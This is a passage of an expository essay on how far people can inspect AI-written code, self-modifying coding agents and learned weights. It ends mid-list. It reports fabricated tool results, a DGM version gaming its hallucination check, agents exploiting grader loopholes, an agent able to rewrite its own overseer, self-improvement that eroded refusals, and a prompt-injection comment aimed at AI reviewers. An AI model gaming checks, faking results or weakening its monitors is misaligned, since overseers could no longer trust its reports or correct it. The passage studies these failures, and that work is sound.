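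It is less clear that this harmed the company. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier ones declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss unnoticed defects, incidents, and code that is hard to maintain. The number of bug fixes per developer grew faster than the number of pull requests, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

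This is probably the strongest evidence that human reading matters less than its defenders think. If a third of changes go in without human review and nothing visibly breaks, a manager could reasonably question the need for reviews. But reverts measure the faults that people notice quickly, such as a page that no longer loads. They are little evidence either way about faults that appear only under a rare condition, such as those in the payroll program's branch for 29 February, and a reader might have caught those earlier.

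The data also come from a single company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and set no limit on what its developers could spend on them. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the researchers are more confident that AI raised output than they are about how much it did.

Code written by AI does not seem to be any easier to review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, but went through a similar number of review rounds. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated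 code than for human-written code. Reviewers may therefore be putting more effort into the AI-written changes they examine, while examining a smaller share of all changes.

### Public code

Much of the new code in open-source projects seems to get little attention, even though it is public and thousands of strangers could read it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments that did exist. Duma and colleagues note that a maintainer may have read a change without leaving a trace, so the share that nobody read may be smaller than 61%.

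*On Autopilot* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help closed without explicit review. About two thirds of these came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved changes from people with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. Ideally, they would do the reverse, since people who know a program less well are more likely to misjudge what a change to it will do.

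Bodkin and colleagues compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026, using open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Among pull requests without detectable AI use, the share that somebody other than the author formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per 1,000 changed lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate. On pull requests with traces of AI use, they fell to 36%.

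Bodkin and colleagues say this decline suggests reduced attention, but there are more innocent explanations. AI tools may produce tidier code that attracts fewer remarks about style, which most review comments were about, or they may pad out changes with repetitive lines that need no comment. These explanations are less convincing for high-volume accounts. Bodkin and colleagues counted 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests in the recent period, against about half in early 2024, and left comments on particular lines in only 3 to 7% of them. Some of the drop in reviews reflects a change in which projects were active. In projects that were active throughout, the typical share reviewed was 40%.

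### Inside the AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI systems report some of the highest shares of AI-written code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. All of these figures are self-reported by companies that sell the tools, and there are several ways to count who wrote a line. Still, these companies' own programmers use the tools all day, so the companies are well placed to know roughly how much code the tools produce.

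The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much code goes unread. A more relevant figure may be Anthropic's estimate, published in September 2026, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. In this category, Claude does most of the task from a high-level request and a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the definition does not require the person to understand the output.

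Some employees have said they no longer read much code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and that his colleagues were rapidly becoming more dependent on the models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, thought that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two people's remarks can't show what everyone at OpenAI does. But both researchers could open the source code at any time, know how to read it, and work on systems whose failures could be serious, and their access doesn't protect anyone if they don't read the code.

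People may also get worse at reading code as they do less of it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. Ferris and Bonilla cite another study in which agents helped people finish a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when the same people had to extend the program without the agent. An engineer who has to correct a system after its own tools have failed is in roughly the same position.

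### The case for machine reviewers

If AI writes more code than people can read, AI might also be able to review it. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review has become redundant and that agents should replace it for most changes. He presents this as a synthesis of existing research rather than a new experiment.

He argues that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people can, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge among colleagues. He also considers it a dead end to have agents write code and people check it, because a person looking at hundreds of lines of plausible code will tend to approve them if they look right and the tests pass, and the queue will grow as the agents get faster. Finally, he thinks human review is no longer worth the time it takes, since developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of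 their working hours on it and a change can wait more than a day for a response. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

The second part of his argument fits what He and colleagues measured. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the extra reviews were mostly approvals without comment. If an organisation tells regulators that a person approves every change, but that person has only 30 seconds for each one, the approval is worth very little.

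The claim that agents can find defects as well as people rests on weaker evidence. Monperrus cites the Microsoft paper to show that people are unreliable at finding deep faults, but its 15% figure does not measure that. His evidence that agents do better comes largely from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems that users had reported in popular Python projects. The agent must change the code so that it passes the project's tests, and Monperrus reports that the best systems now solve more than 80% of the problems. But the agent is given a description of each problem, while a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described, in code that looks fine.

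In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that the subset was no longer a good measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores, and that many of the problems models often failed had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which would lower their scores.

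Monperrus also cites research in which AI reviewers wrote comments about as good as those of trained people on a significant fraction of the test cases. Like the 15% figure, this doesn't show how many defects went without a comment. Neither Monperrus nor He and colleagues give a detection rate for AI reviewers. He and colleagues measured how many changes the AI tools reviewed, not how many defects they caught, and note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. AI reviewers may well be better than the average tired colleague, but an organisation that replaces people with them does so without a figure comparable to Kemerer and Paulk's.

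Monperrus concedes that an unsure agent may silently approve a change that a person would have questioned, and that if the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may miss the kinds of faults the writer tends to introduce. He proposes requiring several independent agents to agree, using specialised models for security, and training reviewers to report how confident they are. As with two human readers, requiring agreement helps only to the extent that the agents miss different things.

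AI reviewers also miss some deliberately hidden changes. Monperrus adds that an attacker could manipulate the reviewer itself, for example with a code comment telling it to overlook a vulnerability, and that nobody has fully solved this problem. Such a comment would probably make a human reader suspicious.

A better argument for machine reviewers may be that people have given up reading code before. Ferris and Bonilla recall that in the 1950s FORTRAN, an early programming language, replaced large amounts of hand-written machine code with code translated automatically by a compiler. Checking every machine instruction gradually became impractical, and engineers turned to standard test suites, comparisons between compilers, and eventually compilers proved correct. Hardly anyone now thinks it reckless to run a program without reading its machine code.

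The comparison is useful but limited, as Ferris and Bonilla say. A compiler translates source code that already states exactly what the program should do. A coding agent has to guess what its user meant from a vague request, works in an environment that changes as it acts, and may rewrite the tests meant to check its work. People stopped reading machine code because they could read the source code instead, and they also had decades to learn how compilers fail.

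### What happened when one operator relied on machine reviewers

Ferris and Bonilla studied a case close to what Monperrus proposes. An operator without formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a system for a healthcare practice that handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. She couldn't have written the code herself, and she couldn't realistically check it by reading all of it. The researchers interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and compared her answers with six months of project records.

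Her procedure was more careful than that of many professional teams. One agent wrote the code, and a second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed each change. Project tests ran automatically, and the operator tried the result on a private copy of the system before approving it. From time to time she had new agents audit larger parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies without showing any model the others' answers. The coding agents had no access to real data.

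The checks themselves kept failing, often in ways that looked like success:

- Several monitors that were supposed to confirm that backups worked checked only that intermediate steps had happened. None of this showed that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running and produced no error.
- A report calculated its pass rate from the checks that returned a result, so a check that never ran disappeared from the total.
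- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the system.

Ferris and Bonilla conclude that the extra reviewers and monitors were useful, but that their outputs "could not be treated as ground truth". The problem was worst where the operator could not check for herself. She could open a page to see whether it worked, but she depended on reports from software to tell whether a backup was any good. This matters for Monperrus's proposal, which uses agents as reviewers because people will not be looking.

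The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes", and she had the system's failures recreated to see whether the tests caught them. This method also gives a real detection rate, because whoever plants the faults knows how many there are. It covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the checks that had built up over the project with four published lists of security requirements. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. An item counted as covered if any check existed for it, whether or not the check worked, so this figure isn't comparable to Fagan's 82%, which is the share of errors found in one program.

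The study covers one operator and one system, and the operator helped create the procedure she describes. It has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether her system had more or fewer faults than one that professional programmers had built and read. It does show that machine reviewers can fail silently even when a conscientious person has set them up, and that she still had to judge what each report proved.

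### Checking whether anybody understands

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead of the code. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors would choose a piece of work at an AI company, such as a change to how it trains a model, and spend up to about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it. The staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices, but not why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can yet be expected to know that. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they understood it.

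The auditors would not need to examine everything. If a fraction f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

So a modest number of audits could show that understanding had declined across a company, but they would be much less likely to find a single dangerous change. If one piece of work in 1,000 contains something that its authors did not understand, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of picking it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore also want auditors to look for warning signs, such as a large change that went through with hardly any comments. No company has tried the scheme yet.

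## Programs that rewrite their own source code

When people change software, a reviewer at least knows when there is something to review, because somebody has submitted a change. A self-modifying program makes its own changes and uses a rule to decide which to keep. Someone who has read version 1 and wants to know about version 50 can either read version 50 or study the rule to see what changes it could have allowed.

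Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, distinguishes carrying out a decision from having the authority to change how it is made, which Tan calls "revision authority". A program that chooses which data a computer keeps in fast memory may make thousands of choices a second without any authority over its own design. Tan holds that an AI can have revision authority over a system's implementation if people keep control of the system's purpose and what counts as correct, a procedure verifies every revision, and the system retains a fallback. The designs that researchers have proposed or built all grant some revision authority and withhold some, and they differ mainly in the checks a rewrite must pass.

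### A proof before every rewrite

The Gödel machine has the strictest standard for changing its own code, since it makes only the rewrites that it can prove useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how it would work.

The machine starts with two subprograms. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code and whatever its designers know about the environment. The axioms also define utility, which is typically the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

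u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time step t, T is the last step, and E is the expected value. The designers might subtract some reward whenever the robot bumps into something.

The searcher tries out candidate rewrites together with possible proofs. If it proves that making a rewrite immediately gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher. Leaving the code alone would let the search continue and perhaps find something better, so the proof also has to show that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore describes accepted rewrites as globally optimal, given the axioms and available resources.

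An inspector would then not have to read version 50, which might be incomprehensible. Anyone who accepted the axioms and the utility function would know that every rewrite had served that function. The same gaps would remain as for the seL4 kernel, because the axioms may misdescribe the world and the utility function may not capture what people want.

Demanding a proof also rules out some real improvements. Any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would probably run out of time and memory long before reaching that limit. Schmidhuber plays this down, arguing that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But programmers improve software every day by trying changes and seeing whether they help, without proving anything.

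### A benchmark instead of a proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A tool for running tests, for example, might help one agent and confuse another, depending on the language model and the task. Their *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM) therefore automates trial and error, testing each rewrite on a coding benchmark.

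The DGM starts with a single coding agent. Its language model is frozen, meaning that its weights never change. Around the model is a small harness in Python, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files, and the agent can edit this harness. Each iteration has five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The DGM picks an agent from its archive of earlier versions. It favours versions that score well and have few offspring, but every version has some chance.
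2. **Diagnose.** The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature to add.
3. **Edit.** The parent receives this proposal as if it were an ordinary programming task and implements it in its own code, which creates a new version.
4. **Test.** The new version attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the strongest versions go on to 200 tasks.
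5. **Archive.** The DGM adds the new version to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

The DGM is designed so that a version can enter the archive without beating its parent. A version's score mainly affects how often the DGM builds on it. Two ancestors of the DGM's best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their parents.

Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the DGM's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run of 80 iterations, its score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have made many of the same improvements. The starting agent could only overwrite whole files, while a later version could replace a single passage of text. Other versions made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

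The gains didn't depend on one model. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues swapped in the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. OpenAI later found faulty tests in this subset of SWE-bench, but both agents faced the same faults, so the comparison probably stands.

The DGM could not change its model's weights, the way it chose parents or the rules of the archive, and every version ran in a sandbox with a time limit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Hyperagents* that the step that turned the logs into an instruction for the next change was also handwritten and fixed.

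*Hyperagents* describes a successor to the DGM in which that step is editable too. A single program contains the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes changes, and it can rewrite both. Over its runs, the program gave itself a persistent memory and a way to track its performance. The rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report preliminary results from letting the system improve that rule. They write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify even how it is evaluated.

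Each of these extensions reduces what people can learn about later versions by reading the starting code. Someone who has read the DGM's code can predict which kinds of version it will favour. If the program can also rewrite its selection rule, they can't, and if it can rewrite its evaluation, a rising score no longer shows that the program is improving.

### A perfect score without a solution

A program can also defeat its evaluation without editing the evaluation itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the DGM on a different problem, in which a language model falsely reports using tools. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a fake tool call and a fake result as ordinary text. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

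The researchers scored each version on how well it prevented the model from imitating tool calls. Whenever the agent actually used a tool, the harness put special markers in the log, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, a version could earn one point for showing no imitation and then a second if the model had used tools every time it was called, for a maximum average of 2.0. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents because they had found that agents cheated more often when the functions were visible. They also told the agents not to change the markers.

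In a run of 150 iterations, version 114 reached a score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The second modification replaced the markers in the log with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result. The check looked for those markers, so it now reported no imitation whether or not the tool calls were real. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

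The edit is a good test of inspection because it is so short. Its comments describe it as recording tool calls in a structured format, a kind of cleanup that a busy reviewer would approve without discussion. The code has no obvious errors. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to know about the check, which was elsewhere, and remember that it depended on the markers.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't explain how they first noticed the hack. They may have been suspicious of a perfect score after two modifications, or they may have compared the scores with what the agent had done. The DGM's stored lineage contains every version, its parent and the difference between their code, so the researchers could attribute the score to one edit and publish that edit. But a lineage only helps someone who already has a reason to look at it. Without human intervention, the DGM would have treated version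 114 as its best and been more likely to choose it as a parent.

Version 96 did not cheat. It came second, with 1.67, so choosing by score alone would have favored the version that concealed invented tool calls. Version 96's ancestors had improved the logging so that the harness could detect these calls more reliably, and had then tried remedies such as deleting a tool call from the model's text if no tool had run. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

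### Putting the grader out of reach

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system called SICA. At each step, the best version so far studies the archive and writes the next version. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in fees to model providers, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems rose from 17% to a best of 53%. The score fluctuated widely, falling from 47% to 27% within four iterations, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

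SICA has an overseer, a language model that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task, and that can cancel its work. The overseer is part of the code that SICA can rewrite. SICA chooses its best version by a formula that gives half the weight to benchmark performance and a quarter each to cost and speed. The overseer costs money to run, so a version that ran it less often might well score higher.

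*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system divided into two parts to prevent agents from changing their own grades. The "genome" holds everything the system may change about itself, including its instructions, tools, notes and procedure for proposing changes. The "kernel" (unrelated to an operating-system kernel), which agents cannot write to, holds the graders, hidden test data, version history and budget, along with anything else that would let an agent change its own grade.

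The kernel accepts a proposed rewrite only under these conditions:

- The rewrite touches at most 12 files, all in the genome, and leaves every kernel file identical to the last byte.
- Performance doesn't fall by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, one of them held out.
- The new version costs no more than 1.5 times as much to run as the old one.
- If performance rises by more than 0.3, the rewrite waits for a person to review it.

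The last condition is sensible because a sudden large gain is often a sign of a broken test. That condition might have caught version 114 of the DGM.

So far the kernel has judged only one rewrite that the system made for itself. The rewrite added four pieces of advice to the system's notes, such as not to repeat searches that earlier notes had already covered. It raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and left the other unchanged at 1.000, but it cost 2.02 times as much, so the kernel rejected it. All of the system's research results therefore came from its original genome, and Ganesan acknowledges that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

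The Infinity Machine also does research by searching for better solutions to open problems, which requires programs that grade the solutions. Agents can write these graders, but a person must normally approve them before they are used. In autonomous mode, three checks replace that approval. The kernel runs the grader on cases with known answers. Another agent tries to fool the grader, and the kernel replays the attempts. Finally, an agent that has never seen the grader writes its own program to check the best solution.

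In the first autonomous run, the agent that was trying to fool the grader found that the grader's record for the largest known code of a certain kind was out of date. It was set at 215 words, but others had already published a code with 223. Without this check, the system would have announced a discovery it hadn't made.

In the second run, all the checks missed a grader that gave worse solutions higher scores. The task was to sort any 31 inputs with a fixed sequence of as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. An agent had entered the scoring range as 186 to 175, but the kernel gives a score of 1 to the first number and 0 to the second. A poor solution with 186 comparisons scored 1, the record scored 5/11, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 4/11. Nobody found a solution with 179, so the mistake did no damage. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on another task.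 The two numbers were visible the whole time, and locking the grader did not prevent the error.

Agents also exploited graders that they couldn't edit. Ganesan counts four such incidents, usually within one round of attempts. One task was to add two 10-digit numbers using a neural network with as few weights as possible. An agent got the grader's count down to one in two and a half minutes by rewriting four other weights as constants in the Python code, where the grader didn't count them. Of the 104 runs recorded across 14 problems, 39 beat the score of the solution they started from, and eight of those did so at least partly because of a grader flaw that Ganesan later fixed.

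In two of the four incidents, the agents had described the loophole in their notes or final message before Ganesan spotted it in the scores. "Reading the notebooks is a cheap detector", Ganesan concludes. This is evidence in favour of inspection, but of what the agents wrote about their work rather than of the code itself, and the method works only as long as agents keep writing such things down. Ganesan gives more credit to hidden test data and to graders that people had deliberately tried to break. The evidence comes from one person running one system, and nobody systematically checked the agents' records for attempts to escape the sandbox.

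### Unwanted change when nobody is attacking

A suspicious reader can spot objective hacking in the score, but other changes affect things the score doesn't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared each agent before and after it improved itself to test whether it had become less safe. Some agents retrained their own weights, while others changed their workflows, tools or memories, which remain readable.

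Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a system that rewrites the workflow of a group of language-model calls to score better on programming tasks. It began with a single call that produced an answer. After 20 iterations, it had settled on a workflow that made three independent attempts and combined them. The researchers gave both workflows requests for harmful code from a safety benchmark. The share of requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

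Shao and colleagues remark that the new workflow looked innocuous. Making several attempts and keeping the best is good practice, but the combining step favored more detailed answers. Given one attempt that contacted an attacker's server and another that only printed a message pretending to, it selected the first. Adding an instruction to pay attention to safety at that step raised refusals slightly, to 13.1%. The effect would probably have been hard to predict by reading the workflow, which never mentions harmful requests, but a test with such requests revealed it immediately.

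Results for tools were more favourable to inspection, since the faults were in the code. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive file, and might write itself a tool to do it. It then had to unpack another, which might contain a path designed to overwrite the computer's list of users. Across eight language models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, either because the tool was faulty or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. A language model judged which cases were unsafe, so the figure is approximate. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning every new tool before an agent stores it, but they didn't test this.

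Researchers also tested how well agents examine other people's code. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When told to assess the project's safety first, the same model refused 69.0% of the time, but still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples.

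An agent's memory is plain text, and the agent can change its own behaviour a great deal by adding to it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this works. The agent saves interactions that earned good feedback and, when it faces a new decision, retrieves the ones that seem most similar.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes only as a reference brought refusals back up to 66.9%. Strategies for fixing bugs seem unlikely to alarm anyone who reads them. Any long set of coding tips might have had a similar effect, even if the agent hadn't written it, but that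 would make the problem more common.

In another experiment, a customer-service agent dealt with 100 rounds of simulated users, and the researchers tested it on 10 queries after every 10 rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The researchers found the cause in the logs. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. But someone who had inspected the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

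A larger version of this test used 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models chose actions that had worked before but harmed the user or the business. Without these histories, none of them did so. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the test measures how easily bad memories can mislead agents but not how often agents acquire them.

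### Reading what the programs wrote

Inspection is still quite useful for these programs, because each rewrite produces source code that people can read. Each version of the Darwin Gödel Machine is an ordinary Python program with a known parent version, and people can go back to an earlier one.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve suggest that machine-written programs can be worth studying. In both, a language model proposes programs to solve a problem, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the search continues from the good ones. Neither system rewrites itself as the DGM does. According to Ganesan, FunSearch evolved short Python functions, while AlphaEvolve works on whole files, and other researchers have applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, geometry and combinatorics. A mathematician can read a short function and try to work out why it succeeds.

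Ganesan gives an example in which a person, by inspecting a mathematical object, came to understand it better than the system that had found it. The Infinity Machine's agents found a quantum state that improved on a published record for sending information through a noisy channel. Ganesan then examined the state and saw that it was made of two separate and much simpler parts. The agents had missed this structure, which explained the improvement.

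Source code sometimes omits facts an inspector needs. The Infinity Machine also redesigned part of a computer chip and cut its energy use per operation by 77.7% in simulations. The final design works only if the rest of the computer takes exactly eight cycles to load each block of weights, as the test program did. An engineer reading the design would also have to know the loading time of every computer that might use it.

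Review time also depends on how long the changes are. One version of the DGM that could edit parts of files was more than 300 lines longer than its parent, and about half of the added lines were tests. Another version implemented the same idea in under 100 additional lines, including tests, and became the ancestor of many later versions. If those two are typical, a person reading 200 lines an hour would need roughly 40 to 140 hours to read all 80 changes. That is feasible for a two-week research project, but much less so for a system that runs continuously. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could make a program's logic increasingly complex and hard to interpret, in which case 200 lines an hour would be optimistic.

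Robeyns and colleagues built a web interface that shows SICA's reasoning, its actions and its calls to other agents at every step. They consider this strong protection as long as the language model's weights stay fixed, because it would then be difficult, though not impossible, for the model to hide messages in its reasoning. For systems that also update their weights, they call observability alone "clearly inadequate".

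An obvious next step is for these programs to change how their own models are trained. Robeyns and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve's results may speed up the training of the model it runs on, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues hope to extend the DGM to rewrite its own training script. People could read that script, but the behaviour it produced would be in the model's weights rather than in the source code.

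## Systems whose behaviour lies in learned weights

The code that runs a language model is short. A few hundred lines of Python can run Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly in 2024, if a standard library handles the arithmetic. The code turns text into numbers, multiplies them by tables of weights layer by layer, and picks the next word. A careful person reading 200 lines an hour could read it in a couple of hours.

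The model has 405 billion weights, so reading one per second without stopping would take about 12,800 years. Reading faster wouldn't help much, because a single weight, such as 0.0132, means nothing by itself. Its effect depends on its input and on the other weights. The same few hundred lines of code would also run a copy retrained to write malware, and reading the code would not reveal which of the two was running.

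Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training starts with random numbers and a huge collection of text. The network predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the training program measures how wrong the prediction was. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

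new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The program repeats this until performance stops improving. Developers then adjust the weights further in much the same way, using people's ratings of the model's answers. The training code specifies how to adjust the weights, but their final values depend on the text and the ratings. This is roughly why Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it.

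### The white-box dispute

People can at least look at every weight. In September 2023 Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI, used this fact to argue for optimism in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She called neural networks "white boxes" because people have "full read-write access to their internals" and can analyse and manipulate them "at essentially no cost". Brains are black boxes by comparison, because electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of a person's 86 billion neurons. Parents therefore have to shape children from the outside with role models, rewards and punishments, and sometimes get the opposite of what they wanted. Developers, by contrast, can calculate how to change each weight to improve the network on any criterion they specify.

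Belrose also claimed that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because its calculation would include any secret plan a network had to kill people. Gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well, and such a plan would not improve people's ratings, so training would almost surely make it less likely.

Critics objected most strongly to the idea that analysing a trained model takes no effort. They compared the model to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. A software engineer can look at every bit of a terabyte of compiled code, but few engineers would call it a white box. Belrose answered that the gradient was a big part of her argument, since people can retrain a trillion weights to do many different things, whereas compiled code is hard to reshape. But being easy to reshape doesn't make a model easy to understand, just as people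 can adjust a sealed box with knobs on the outside without knowing how it works inside.

Quintin Pope, who wrote a longer version of the argument with Belrose, later said that it had almost nothing to do with understanding what happens inside a network. He meant that people control a system better when they can optimise its weights directly, even if they have no idea how it works. So the best-known argument from white-box access supports altering a network's weights, but gives little support to the hope that people can predict what a network will do by inspecting it.

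Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggested that everyone stop using the terms "white box" and "black box" and agree on two facts. The first is that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to satisfactorily explain why it didn't answer "banana". By contrast, the people who write the Linux kernel can usually explain its behaviour quickly, often within minutes. The second is that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations (the numbers the network computes for a particular input) and can run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even to a mouse's brain. Byrnes thinks neither fact alone is enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

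Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, responded to Pope and Belrose's essay in a comment under Byrnes's post. He agreed that white-box access gives developers an advantage over parents, as does better control over what the system encounters and is rewarded for. But he worried about systems much smarter than any person, working in places that are hard to monitor. Training on ratings favours answers that look good to the rater, so a system might learn to introduce subtle errors that earn it a higher score. It might also learn to pursue presses of the thumbs-up button instead of the satisfaction of the person pressing it, because the two always coincided in training. Access to the weights solves neither problem, since gradient descent optimises for whatever score people supply.

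Byrnes had also objected that the most powerful future systems may not be trained like today's language models. If a system changes its own weights as it works, as a brain does, the results of an experiment on it may no longer hold once it has learned something new. Belrose replied that her argument requires only that people use white-box optimisation to shape AI, not that AI resemble a language model. Researchers can let a system learn in different environments and observe the results. They can also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in words, or return it to an earlier state. This answer is fairly good for a system in a laboratory but weaker for one that learns from customers, like the service agent that behaved safely for 50 rounds and then learned to hand out refunds.

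Much of this dispute is about words. Both sides accept that people can see and adjust every number in a network, but different fields use "white box" in different ways. Two of the remaining questions are factual: whether gradient descent would remove a hidden plan, and how long it takes to understand a network. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, doubted Byrnes's estimate of "decades" and guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous theory and toolkit in less than ten years, unless developers kept switching to new kinds of network. There is now some evidence on how long it takes.

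### Turning access into understanding

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. At any point in the network, the activations are a long list of numbers, and many concepts correspond to a particular pattern across the whole list, called a feature. Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and being in an evaluation.

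*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares the main ways to find features. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one concept in the activations. Probes take little compute, but they can only find concepts that researchers thought to look for, and they may pick up information that the network contains but never uses. Sparse dictionary learning breaks the activations down into features without anyone choosing them in advance. It takes a lot of compute, and researchers then have to work out what each feature means, for example by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

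Researchers also trace circuits, the chains of features that lead from an input to an output. An attribution graph is a diagram of such a chain for one input. It can show which earlier features caused an answer, but it may not apply to other inputs.

Researchers check an explanation by removing a feature from the network's activations, or substituting another, and then running the rest of the network. If the output changes as they predicted, the feature was helping to produce it. Otherwise, the feature may have been correlated with the output without affecting it.

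### The global workspace paper

Gurnee and colleagues introduce a method called the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a list of words. It has four steps:

1. Take the activations at one layer and calculate how a small change in each of them would change the network's final layer, both at that point in the text and at every later point. The table of these effects is a Jacobian matrix.
2. Average the tables over many positions and 1,000 pieces of text. This produces one table, J, for each layer.
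3. For a new input, multiply the activations h by J.
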